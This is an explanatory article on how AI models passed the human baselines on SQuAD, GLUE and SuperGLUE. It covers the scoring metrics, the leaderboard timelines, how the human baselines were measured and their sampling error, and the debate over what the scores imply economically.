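# How Quickly AI Systems Passed the Human Baselines on GLUE and SuperGLUE

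## What GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD test and how they are scored

GLUE and SuperGLUE are benchmarks, or standard sets of test items, for natural language understanding (NLU), the branch of AI concerned with drawing correct conclusions from text. Researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, in April 2018. Largely the same group, joined by Facebook AI Research, released the harder SuperGLUE in May 2019. Both are in English, and both compare AI systems with a human baseline, a score for people on the same tasks, usually estimated by paying crowdworkers to answer a sample of the items online. A system first beat GLUE's human baseline in June 2019. No system beat SuperGLUE's until January 2021, when one model from Microsoft and one from Google did, as VentureBeat reported in *AI models from Microsoft and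 Google already surpass human performance*. The speed of these results became a common example of fast AI progress. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, is an older reading test with a similar history.

### The leaderboard format

The organisers of such a benchmark publish training examples with the correct answers, or labels, and a smaller labelled development set on which teams can check their work. They also publish the test items but withhold the labels. A team runs its system on the test items and uploads the answers. A server marks them and ranks the system on a public leaderboard by one headline score. For SQuAD, Stanford University withholds the test questions as well. On the leaderboard page, it asks teams to submit the model itself, which it then runs.

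Hidden labels are meant to stop a team from training its system on the answers. But GLUE reuses existing datasets, and only four of its nine test sets have labels that had never been public. Repeated submissions also let a team tune its system to the hidden labels by trial and error, so SuperGLUE limits each user to two submissions a day and six a month.

### SQuAD

For *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), crowdworkers read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, wrote questions about them and highlighted each answer in the text, producing 107,785 question-answer pairs. In one passage, precipitation "falls under gravity"; the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". A system must select the answer from the words of the passage, without a list of options.

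SQuAD reports two scores. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the answer matches a reference answer word for word, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's words that occur in the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the system's answer). If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough", the exact match score is 0. For F1, precision is 2 out of 2 and recall, without "the", is 2 out of 4, so the score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Most human "errors" on SQuAD were disagreements over inessential words, which is why people scored 77.0 on exact match but 86.8 on F1 in the first release. For version 1.1, the human scores are 82.3 and 91.2.

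Every question in that version has an answer in the passage, so a system can do well by choosing whatever phrase looks most related to the question. To counter this strategy, *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the passage cannot answer. Crowdworkers wrote them to resemble the answerable questions and made sure that each passage contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whaling. The passage mentions the treaty without naming it, but it does name the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which a system might wrongly choose. A system gets credit for an unanswerable question only if it abstains. Since about half the test questions are unanswerable, a program that always abstains gets an F1 of 48.9. The best system tested in the paper scored 66.3, compared with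 85.8 for the same design on version 1.1 and 89.5 for people on version 2.0.

### GLUE

SQuAD is a single task, and a system can become very good at one task without being good at much else. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed GLUE to favour methods that are useful across many tasks. It has nine tasks, each of which presents one sentence or a pair.

| Task | What the system decides | Training examples | Metric |
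|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical English? | 8,500 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | accuracy |
| MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | 3,700 | accuracy and F1 |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing? | 364,000 | accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | How similar in meaning are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | two correlations with human ratings |
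| MNLI | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | accuracy on two test sections |
| QNLI | Does this Wikipedia sentence contain the answer to this question? | 105,000 | accuracy |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 2,500 | accuracy |
| WNLI | Does a sentence still follow from the original after a noun takes the place of its pronoun? | 634 | accuracy |

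Accuracy is the percentage of items that a system labels correctly. It can be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the other. In QQP, 63% of the question pairs do not match, so a system that always answered "no" would get 63% accuracy on data with that balance. Its F1 would be zero, because F1 on a yes/no task measures only how well a system finds the "yes" cases. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation for a similar reason. It runs from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing scores 0.

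The last four rows of the table are all forms of textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Entailment therefore makes up four ninths of the GLUE score. QNLI converts SQuAD into an entailment task, and WNLI does the same with the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. At launch, the best system averaged 70.0 over the nine tasks, and no system did better on WNLI than always choosing the most common label would.

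### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The systems that then climbed the leaderboard learned in two stages. In pretraining, a model trains on a large amount of general, unlabelled text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google model pretrained on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. The model learned to predict a random 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), most of which were blanked out, and to tell whether one stretch of text really followed another. In fine-tuning, the pretrained model trains further on labelled examples of a single task, with one new output layer to produce the answer. BERT needed a separate fine-tuned copy for each task, but starting from the pretrained model, the paper's results could be reproduced in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a Google AI processor. BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, compared with 72.8 for the previous leading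 model, OpenAI's GPT. This two-stage method affects the pace of progress because a better pretrained model can raise the scores on all the tasks at once.

### SuperGLUE

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) kept GLUE's format but replaced most of the tasks with ones that were hard for BERT but manageable for people. Seven of its eight tasks have fewer than 10,000 training examples. The items are also more varied than GLUE's, and some involve whole paragraphs.

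COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) tests causal reasoning. In one item, the system is given the premise "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and must choose the cause from two options, "The sun was rising" and "The grass was cut". The first is correct.

WiC (Word-in-Context) tests whether a system can tell if a word has the same meaning in two contexts. For example, "board" appears in "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows", and the correct answer is no. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) took the contexts in *WiC* from example sentences in dictionaries and similar resources. Many cases are less clear than this one. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) points out that the task supplies no list of senses, so a system has to determine how finely to divide a word's meanings. People face the same difficulty, which may partly explain why their accuracy on WiC is only 80%.

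SuperGLUE keeps RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) from GLUE. In one example, the text includes "Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve ...", and the hypothesis is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." The correct label is "not entailment" because nothing in the text implies the hypothesis, even though many readers will know that he had an accident when he fell from a horse.

CB (CommitmentBank) is another entailment task, built on short texts in which a speaker may or may not be committed to the truth of a clause ("do you think we are, setting a trend?"). WSC is the Winograd Schema Challenge again, but as a direct question about whether a pronoun refers to a given noun. The remaining three are reading tests. BoolQ pairs each yes/no question from a Google user with a Wikipedia passage. ReCoRD removes a name from a statement about a news article, and the system picks the missing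 name from those in the article. MultiRC gives a paragraph, a question and a list of candidate answers, any number of which may be right. F1 is calculated over all the candidates together, while exact match credits a question only if the system judges every candidate correctly.

SuperGLUE also has two diagnostic sets that do not count towards the overall score. One contains entailment pairs, originally written for GLUE, that experts tagged by linguistic phenomenon, such as double negation. The other, Winogender, checks for gender bias with pairs of items that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. Its parity score is the percentage of pairs for which the system gives both items the same answer. A system that always gives the same answer gets a perfect parity score, so the score means little unless accuracy is also high.

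### How eight tasks become one number

GLUE and SuperGLUE both use a macro-average, so every task counts equally regardless of its size. If a task has two metrics, they are averaged first. The SuperGLUE human baseline is calculated as follows.

| Task | Human scores | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| CB | 95.8 (F1), 98.9 (accuracy) | 97.35 |
| COPA | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MultiRC | 81.8 (F1), 51.9 (exact match) | 66.85 |
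| ReCoRD | 91.7 (F1), 91.3 (exact match) | 91.5 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| WSC | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The eight task scores add up to 718.3, which gives an average of 89.8. Averaging all eleven figures directly would instead give 88.5.

The SuperGLUE score is an equally weighted average of eight task scores, so a gain of eight points on one task raises the total by one point. Wang and colleagues weighted the tasks equally because they lacked a fair way to set other weights, but this gives the small tasks a great deal of influence. WSC has 146 test items and ReCoRD has about 10,000, so each WSC item counts nearly seventy times as much as a ReCoRD item.

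The human total of 89.8 is also an average of uneven task scores, which range from 66.85 on MultiRC to 100 on COPA and WSC. No system can beat people on COPA or WSC, so it has to beat them on other tasks to pass 89.8, and MultiRC leaves the most room. A system could score eight points below people on WSC, slightly more than eight points above them on MultiRC and the same on every other task, and still have a higher average.

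### Passing the baseline, saturation and the two clocks

Passing the human baseline means only that a system's overall score has exceeded the human one on the public leaderboard for the first time. The headroom, which is the gap between the best system and the human baseline, is then gone, but the benchmark may still distinguish better systems from worse ones until it becomes saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top systems are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. This definition does not use human scores. Systems can remain well spread out after passing the human baseline, or bunch together far below it, which the paper calls stagnation.

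To measure how closely the top scores bunch together, Akhtar and her co-authors divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, then compute exp(−R²). The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise. In calculating the standard error, they use the square root of the number of test items instead of the number itself, so that very large tests do not dominate. This choice greatly affects the result. If the best system scores 90% and the fifth 89% on a test of 10,000 items, the index is 0.95 with the square root, in their "very high" band, but 0.005 with the full number, or "very low". When they checked the effect of this switch on their 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same band, but the ranking hardly changed, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for declaring any one of them saturated.

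How long systems took to pass the human baseline depends on whether the count starts at the benchmark's release or at the publication of its baseline. For GLUE, these are about thirteen months apart. The original paper had no human score for the nine tasks, only one for the diagnostic set, based on 100 examples labelled by six NLP researchers. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) supplied the figure of 87.1 in May 2019, when the best system had already reached 83.9. Counting from release therefore covers the whole rise from 70.0 to the human level, while counting from the baseline covers only the last 3.2 points. SuperGLUE was released in May 2019 with a human baseline 18 points above the strongest system its creators had tested, so its two starting points are the same.

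## How long each human baseline lasted on the leaderboards

AI systems took between 10 and 27 months from a benchmark's release to pass its human baseline. The SQuAD figures below come from Stanford University's leaderboard, where the early scores are the best from the first day with entries. For GLUE and SuperGLUE, the early score is the highest among the systems the creators tested.

| Benchmark | Release | Early score | Human baseline | First system above it | Months |
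|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, exact match | June 2016 | 60.47 | 82.30 | r-net+ (Microsoft), 82.65, 3 January 2018 | 19 |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | June 2016 | 70.70 | 91.22 | nlnet (Microsoft), 91.68, 26 September 2018 | 27 |
| SQuAD 2.0, exact match | May 2018 | 63.37 | 86.83 | BERT + DAE + AoA (HIT and iFLYTEK), 87.15, 20 March 2019 | 10 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | May 2018 | 66.25 | 89.45 | the same system, 89.47, 20 March 2019 | 10 |
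| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | MT-DNN (Microsoft), 87.6, 6 June 2019 | 13 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | T5 + Meena (Google), 90.2, 5 January 2021, or another system a few days earlier | 20 |

SuperGLUE is the newest of the four benchmarks, but its baseline lasted longer than GLUE's and twice as long as SQuAD 2.0's, so the times do not get steadily shorter. Yet SuperGLUE started with a smaller gap between systems and people than SQuAD 2.0, where the best early system was 23 F1 points below people.

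### SQuAD

The first headlines about computers reading better than people came in January 2018. On 3 January, Microsoft Research Asia submitted r-net+, an ensemble (several trained models whose predictions are combined). It scored 82.650 on exact match, compared with 82.304 for people. Alibaba's entry of 5 January scored 82.440. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reports that Alibaba said it was first because Microsoft's result became final a day after its own. Microsoft said the two companies were tied.

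Both systems were still almost three points below people on F1, which is arguably the fairer comparison because it is more lenient about inessential words. The human baseline on F1 lasted almost nine months longer. Microsoft's nlnet missed it by 0.019 points on 9 September and passed it on 26 September. Systems had therefore passed both human scores on SQuAD 1.1 before BERT joined the leaderboard nine days later, with an F1 of 93.2 as an ensemble and 91.8 as a single model.

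*Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, concluded that they are not. Its main reason was that the test passage always contains the exact answer, so a system can succeed with the equivalent of a single cut and paste.

SQuAD 2.0 removed that guarantee, but its baseline lasted only ten months. Much of the improvement came from BERT. The best F1 score without it was 78.0, in early November 2018. Three days later, Google's single BERT model scored 83.1. By March 2019, teams were adding components to BERT and overtaking each other every week or two. An ensemble from a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company iFLYTEK passed the human F1 score by 0.022 points. The highest F1 scores, 95.7 on version 1.1 and 93.2 on version 2.0, both date from mid-2021.

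### GLUE

The top GLUE score rose from 70.0 at launch to 80.5 with BERT in October 2018 and 83.9 by 24 May 2019. On 6 June, Microsoft's MT-DNN (Multi-Task Deep Neural Network), which builds on BERT and trains on several tasks together, scored 87.6 and passed the human baseline of 87.1. This was 13 days after the date on the paper that describes the baseline. The baseline may have been public before the paper was, so it lasted at least 13 days.

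The timing depended on one task, the pronoun puzzles of WNLI. Earlier versions of MT-DNN had scored 65.1 on it, the same as always choosing the more common label, while people scored 95.9. In Microsoft's example, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. GLUE treats such puzzles as textual entailment. Microsoft's new method instead measured how similar in meaning the pronoun was to each noun it might refer to, which raised the WNLI score to 89.0.

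WNLI is one of GLUE's nine equally weighted tasks, so MT-DNN's gain of 23.9 points on it added about 2.7 points (23.9 / 9) to the overall score. Without that gain, MT-DNN would have scored 84.9, below both the human baseline and the second-best system at the time, which scored 86.3. The WNLI test set has only 146 items, so the whole gain comes from about 35 answers, and about seven more mistakes would have put MT-DNN below the human baseline. GLUE was meant to reward methods that help across many tasks, but a method built for one small task determined when a system passed the baseline.

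Low scores on WNLI had also masked how well systems did on the other tasks. Without WNLI, MT-DNN averaged 87.4 on the remaining eight tasks and people averaged 86.0. The leading system of 24 May averaged about 86.2 on those eight if it scored 65.1 on WNLI, as was typical at the time. Systems were therefore probably slightly ahead of people on the eight tasks before June. On QQP, the task of matching duplicate questions, they had been ahead since GLUE's release. Julian Michael, who created GLUE with Wang and colleagues, later pointed this out and added that the team had not yet calculated human performance.

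On other tasks, people stayed ahead for much longer. According to Microsoft, the last two were MNLI and RTE, both entailment tasks, where no system matched people until its T-NLRv5 model did in late 2021. That was two and a half years after MT-DNN passed the overall baseline. The top GLUE score was 91.3 on 1 January 2022.

### SuperGLUE

SuperGLUE's human baseline at first seemed likely to be passed even sooner than GLUE's. In 2019, Facebook's RoBERTa, which keeps BERT's basic design but trains for longer on more text, reached 84.6, according to the benchmark-tracking site CodeSOTA. Google's T5 then reached 88.9 within five months of the launch, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, part of a yearly survey of AI from Stanford University. T5 had closed 17.4 points, or 95%, of the original 18.3-point gap to the human baseline.

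T5, short for Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer, treats every task as turning one text into another, whereas BERT needs a new output layer for each task. For an entailment item, T5 reads the two sentences and writes the name of the label. For a reading question, it writes the answer. One design can therefore handle all the tasks, and training can mix them. T5 had 11 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), about thirty times as many as the larger version of BERT.

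AI systems took about 15 months to gain the last 0.9 points. Google's T5 + Meena scored 90.2 on 5 January 2021. VentureBeat reported at the time that Google had not yet explained what it had improved. On the 6 January leaderboard, an ensemble of Microsoft's DeBERTa models scored 90.3. Microsoft reported 89.9 for a single model.

A system may have reached the baseline a few days before these dates. The forecasting site Metaculus resolved Matthew_Barnett's (2020) question, *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline on SuperGLUE*, as 30 December 2020. The AI Index's later chart of SuperGLUE records also shows a point in December.

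DeBERTa had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a seventh as many as T5, so size alone does not explain its score. Microsoft credited three changes:

- **Separate content and position.** BERT adds a word's meaning and its position together into one vector, or list of numbers. DeBERTa keeps two vectors and uses both when it calculates how strongly one word bears on another. "Deep" and "learning", for example, are much more closely connected when they are next to each other.
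- **Absolute positions.** Suppose that pretraining hides "store" and "mall" in "a new store opened beside the new mall". The words around them are similar, but only "store" is the subject. DeBERTa therefore takes account of where each word stands in the whole sentence just before it makes its guess.
- **Small disturbances in fine-tuning.** The training procedure slightly alters the vectors that represent the words and pushes the model to give the same output anyway. DeBERTa first rescales the vectors, which makes this more stable in large models.

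The single model's lead of 0.1 points equals 0.8 points on one task, only slightly more than the almost 0.7 points that a single WSC item is worth. The ensemble's lead of 0.5 points was more substantial. Microsoft itself wrote that DeBERTa was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding, because people can combine what they know from different tasks to do a new one with little or no demonstration.

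Progress after that was slow. The top score on 14 June 2021 was 90.4, according to the result of another Metaculus question (MetaculusOutlooks, 2020). Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 reached 90.6 later that year, Google's ST-MoE-32B reached 91.2 in 2022, and Vega v2, from the Chinese retailer JD.com, reached 91.3 that October. The record had risen by one point in 21 months, and the top scores were close together, as is typical of a saturated benchmark. CodeSOTA dates the end of active competition to late 2022.

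### The AI Index and the forecasters

SuperGLUE came out in May 2019, a month before MT-DNN passed the GLUE human baseline, so its creators were responding to the shrinking gap between systems and the baseline. The 2019 AI Index, which helped to make these results a standard example of fast progress, gave a slightly different order of events. It called progress on GLUE "so dramatic" that GLUE's creators had needed a harder benchmark once systems surpassed people.

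The same edition quoted Sam Bowman, whose group at New York University had developed both benchmarks. He said that researchers were solving hard tasks "just about as fast as we can dream them up", and that the field had never been in a remotely similar position. But he limited this claim to classifying sentences and paragraphs, and stressed that "we haven't solved language understanding yet in any satisfying way". He said current methods had clear weaknesses that researchers lacked clear and fair ways to measure.

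DeBERTa led SuperGLUE by the time of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (AI Index, 2021), which concluded that language technology was advancing faster than the tests used to measure it. The report cautioned that a higher average did not mean that systems had surpassed people on every task. It also compared the two versions of SQuAD, on which systems took 25 months and then 10 months to pass the human F1 score. The 25 months are counted from the first leaderboard entries in August 2016. Counted from the same date, systems took 16 months to pass the human exact-match score, so the apparent speed-up depends a good deal on the metric.

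In 2019, the AI Index had also worked with Metaculus to ask whether a single model would score at least 90 on SuperGLUE by May 2020. When the AI Index went to press, the median of 127 predictions was a 90% chance. T5 came close with 88.9, but no model reached 90 in time. Metaculus' *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019) shows that the question resolved as "No", with the community's forecast at 85%. Google and Microsoft announced their first scores above 90 about eight months after the deadline.

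The later Metaculus question opened in August 2020, and its 37 forecasters erred in the other direction. Their median date, 11 March 2021, was about ten weeks too late. Neither group was far off, but the first had been very confident. Early gains on a benchmark did not reliably predict how long the last point would take.

### The argument over economic impact

Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to examine what such trends implied about AI's effect on the economy. Unlike the BERT and T5 systems on the leaderboards, GPT-3 could attempt a task from a few examples in its input, without fine-tuning. It beat fine-tuned systems on some tests but, as the AI Index noted, not on SuperGLUE or SQuAD 2.0.

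OpenAI had published results for eight models of different sizes. Finnveden put the scores on a common scale, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is the maximum. On a test with two equally likely answers, for example, 75% accuracy becomes 0.5. He then related these scores to each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Earlier research had found that loss falls predictably as models and their training data grow, so he could estimate a larger model's loss and use it to estimate the model's likely benchmark scores.

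A straight-line projection probably reaches scores above 90% too early, since progress tends to slow near the top. An S-shaped curve levels off, but Finnveden thought it more likely to underestimate progress than to overestimate it. He also warned that the projections became much less reliable the further they extended.

Finnveden would not have been very impressed by a fine-tuned model that matched people on any one of these tests, because it might rely on statistical patterns in the data. He would have been much more impressed by a single model that matched people on almost all of them when given at most 100 examples of each. He expected developers could quite easily adapt such a model to parts of customer service, personal assistance and research assistance, though it would probably remain much worse than people at many other important tasks.

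Michael replied in the comments that benchmark scores are weak evidence of when a system will become economically useful. He pointed out that T5 was already close to the human baseline on SuperGLUE and had not transformed the economy. Many jobs also require more than correct answers. A customer-service system has to take the right actions in other software, and journalists have to decide what is newsworthy, win the trust of sources and take responsibility for what they publish. Michael expected large productivity gains from automation soon, but he doubted that SuperGLUE scores could predict them any better than scores on much older benchmarks.

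He made an exception for tests that closely resemble a real business need. QQP reflects a problem that Quora has, and the BoolQ questions come from real Google searches. COPA and WSC have clear answers, but it is hard to turn the ability to solve them into a product.

Finnveden answered that people had automated a lot over the past two centuries with machines that could not be held accountable. Many uses tolerate an error rate of 0.1% to 1%, and popular services such as Google Translate do worse than that. He also argued that benchmark items are often made difficult on purpose, so a system that gets 90% of them right might get at least 99% right in ordinary use. Michael thought that most test items were easier than real work, and that matching people on SuperGLUE did not show that a system was reliable, because the human answers were unreliable.

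T5 is good evidence against treating a fine-tuned model's SuperGLUE score as a sign of economic impact. It is weaker evidence against Finnveden's forecast, which was about models that had not been optimised for the benchmark.

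## How the human baselines were measured

MT-DNN passed the GLUE baseline by 0.5 points, and a single DeBERTa model passed the SuperGLUE baseline by 0.1. With margins this small, the result depends on details such as who took the tests, how much they practiced and how many items they answered.

### GLUE

Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers through an online platform called Hybrid. For each task, workers read short instructions and answered 20 practice examples, and they could click a button to see the correct labels. Workers who got less than 65% right could not continue. This was a weak filter, because they could change their answers after seeing the labels.

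The researchers then drew 500 random test items per task (145 for WNLI), collected answers from five workers for each item and took the majority vote. For STS-B, where the answer is a number, they averaged the five answers. GLUE's organisers scored the results against the hidden labels, which gave the average score of 87.1.

People did better than BERT on six of the nine tasks and worse on MRPC, QQP and QNLI. The table gives F1 for MRPC and QQP and accuracy for QNLI. "Unanimous" refers to items on which all five workers agreed.

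| | People | BERT | People, unanimous | BERT, unanimous | BERT, at most 500 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 86.3 | 89.3 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 80.7 |
| QQP | 59.5 | 72.1 | 74.1 | 78.0 | 51.2 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 85.7 |
| GLUE average | 87.1 | 80.5 | 93.7 | 83.5 | 68.5 |

The largest loss was on QQP, where it is hard to tell what counts as the same question. According to the official labels, asking how to prepare for a job interview is the same as asking how to prepare for a first job interview. But asking which European countries offer Indian citizens mostly free university education is different from asking which countries offer Indian students free education. Nangia and Bowman could not write concise instructions that matched such labels. BERT had 364,000 labelled pairs to learn the distinction from, while people had 20.

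The unanimous items tested this explanation, since workers are more likely to disagree when the instructions are unclear. On these items, people overtook BERT on MRPC and QNLI and came much closer on QQP. The average gap between people and BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2, an increase of 3.6, although the paper's text gives the increase as 3.1. The results fit the explanation, but the test favours people. Removing the items on which workers disagreed removes many that the majority got wrong, while BERT's errors don't affect which items are removed. BERT's score also rose by three points, so some of the removed items were probably just hard.

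BERT depended heavily on its training examples. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned it on at most 500 examples per task, its average fell to 68.5, slightly below the best system at GLUE's launch, and it did worse than people on all nine tasks. Even 500 examples is 25 times as many as the workers saw, though the workers also had a lifetime of experience with English. The leaderboard therefore compared people who were new to a task with systems that had trained on it extensively.

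Annotators with more expertise would have raised the baseline. In an earlier study of CoLA, the grammar task, a majority vote of five linguistics PhD students scored 71.3, while the crowdworkers used for the GLUE baseline scored 66.4. CoLA is one ninth of the GLUE score, so using the students' result would add about 0.5 points and bring the human average to about 87.6, the same as MT-DNN's.

### SuperGLUE

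Wang and colleagues measured human performance on four of SuperGLUE's eight tasks and took the other four scores from earlier papers. For the new measurements, workers practised on up to 30 examples, checking each answer as they went. To continue, they had to complete at least five and score at or above the median, a stricter filter than GLUE's.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) compares the procedures used to obtain all these scores. The table combines its figures with those in the original papers.

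| Task | Items people answered | How the answers became a score | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, CB, COPA | 100 each | majority vote of five | $23.75 |
| WSC | all 146 | majority vote of five | $23.75 |
| RTE | 500 | majority vote of five | $17 |
| WiC | 350 | mean of four people's scores | not stated |
| MultiRC | 166 questions | combined decisions of four people | not stated |
| ReCoRD | all 10,000 | one person's answer to each item | $3.60 |

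Some of the datasets contain only items that people had already answered correctly or agreed on. *ReCoRD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) generated queries automatically from news articles and discarded those that an existing reading system could answer. Crowdworkers answered about half of the remaining queries correctly. The test set contains only queries that two workers had both answered correctly, and the human exact-match score of 91.3 comes from a third worker's answers. It is reasonable to filter out ambiguous queries this way, but the resulting score does not measure how well people answer queries of this kind in general. Similarly, CB includes only texts on which annotators had agreed more than 80% of the time.

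Wang and colleagues also dropped tasks on which people had little or no advantage over BERT. On PAWS-Wiki, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. On spotting insincere Quora questions, BERT had an F1 of 67.2 and people 66.7. The researchers cautioned that these human scores depended on how clear their instructions were and on the workers' ability and engagement. Dropping such tasks made sense because the benchmark needed room for models to improve, but it also means that SuperGLUE's initial gap of 18 points partly reflects the choice of tasks and is not an estimate of how far people were ahead in language understanding as a whole.

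### Sampling error

On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only a sample of the test items, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. If people answer a proportion p of n random items correctly, the standard error of their score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For BoolQ, p is 0.89 and n is 100, so the standard error is 3.1 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, in each direction, so the human score could plausibly be anywhere from 83 to 95.

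The error of the 89.8 average is smaller, because errors on different tasks partly cancel out. A rough estimate needs a few assumptions:

- **BoolQ, WiC and RTE:** the formula gives standard errors of 3.1, 2.1 and 1.1 points.
- **COPA:** people made no mistakes on 100 items, so the formula gives zero. A more realistic value is 1.0, which is what it gives for a true score of 99%.
- **CB:** half of the score is an F1 averaged over three labels, and a few mistakes on the rarest label can change it considerably. The estimate here is 2.0.
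- **WSC, ReCoRD and MultiRC:** people answered the whole test set, so there is no sampling error.

If the errors are independent, the standard error of the average is √(3.1² + 2.1² + 1.1² + 1.0² + 2.0²) / 8, or about 0.56 points. The 95% interval is therefore about ±1.1 points, from 88.7 to 90.9. Treating MultiRC's 166 questions as a sample too would widen it to about ±1.3 points.

DeBERTa's margins of 0.1 points for the single model and 0.5 for the ensemble are well within this range. T5's score of 88.9 in late 2019 was already inside it, and the first score above it was ST-MoE-32B's 91.2 in 2022. Given sampling error alone, systems could have reached the human level at any time from 2019 to 2022. The GLUE baseline used larger samples, but the metrics for CoLA and QQP vary more than accuracy does, so its error is also roughly one point, about twice MT-DNN's margin.

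### Where DeBERTa beat people and where it did not

The task scores in the next table come from *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020). Where a task has two metrics, the score is their average. The figures in brackets are differences from the human score.

| Task | People | DeBERTa, single model | DeBERTa, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 66.85 | 75.95 (+9.1) | 75.95 (+9.1) |
| ReCoRD | 91.5 | 94.3 (+2.8) | 94.3 (+2.8) |
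| BoolQ | 89.0 | 90.4 (+1.4) | 90.4 (+1.4) |
| RTE | 93.6 | 93.2 (−0.4) | 93.2 (−0.4) |
| CB | 97.35 | 96.05 (−1.3) | 96.65 (−0.7) |
| COPA | 100.0 | 96.8 (−3.2) | 98.4 (−1.6) |
| WiC | 80.0 | 76.4 (−3.6) | 77.5 (−2.5) |
| WSC | 100.0 | 95.9 (−4.1) | 95.9 (−4.1) |

People scored higher than both the single DeBERTa model and the ensemble on five of the eight tasks. DeBERTa passed the overall baseline because of MultiRC, much as MT-DNN had passed the GLUE baseline because of WNLI. On the other seven tasks, people averaged 93.1, the single model 91.9 and the ensemble 92.3.

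The human score on MultiRC is low mainly because people got only 51.9 on exact match, which requires judging every candidate answer to a question correctly. *Looking Beyond the Surface* (Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2018) gave each question between five and six candidates on average. Someone who judged 89% of the candidates correctly would get every candidate right on only about half of the questions, if the mistakes were independent. DeBERTa scored higher on exact match, but it still misjudged at least one candidate on more than a third of the questions.

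By 2023, the best systems had also passed people on CB and RTE. According to the leaderboard scores that Declerck and colleagues collected, people were still ahead on WiC, COPA and WSC, with perfect scores on the last two.

### Objections to the comparison

Declerck and colleagues argue that the comparison was unfair to people. The most glaring problem, they say, is that people and systems mostly answered different sets of items. On BoolQ, for example, systems answered all 3,245 questions, while people answered 100. This is a good reason to distrust small margins, but testing people on a random sample does not systematically lower their score. Sampling also cannot explain DeBERTa's largest advantages, which were on MultiRC and ReCoRD, because by the critics' count people answered the full test sets for both.

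The human scores do not all measure the same thing. Those for BoolQ, CB, COPA, WSC and RTE are based on majority votes, but those for ReCoRD and WiC are not. A majority vote removes many individual errors. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 94% of the time.

But a vote would probably have helped less on WiC. Two of the WiC annotators labelled the same 50 items and agreed on 80% of them. If each was right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, they would have agreed on only 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). They probably shared many of their "wrong" answers, and voting cannot correct shared mistakes.

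Declerck and colleagues also suggest that low pay may have made workers less careful. DeBERTa had its largest leads on ReCoRD, where pay was lowest at $3.60 an hour, and MultiRC, where pay is unknown. This is suggestive, but they did not test whether better-paid workers would score higher.

Some of the official labels are also wrong. In one MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is labeled correct but "The object's mass" is labeled incorrect. Anyone who treats the two alike gets one wrong and loses the exact-match point. In BoolQ, the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "yes", although the passage describes shower gel as an acceptable substitute for shampoo. In RTE, a statement that few women sit in parliament in most Pacific countries is labeled as entailing that women are poorly represented in parliament generally.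 Declerck and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so the examples do not show how common such errors are.

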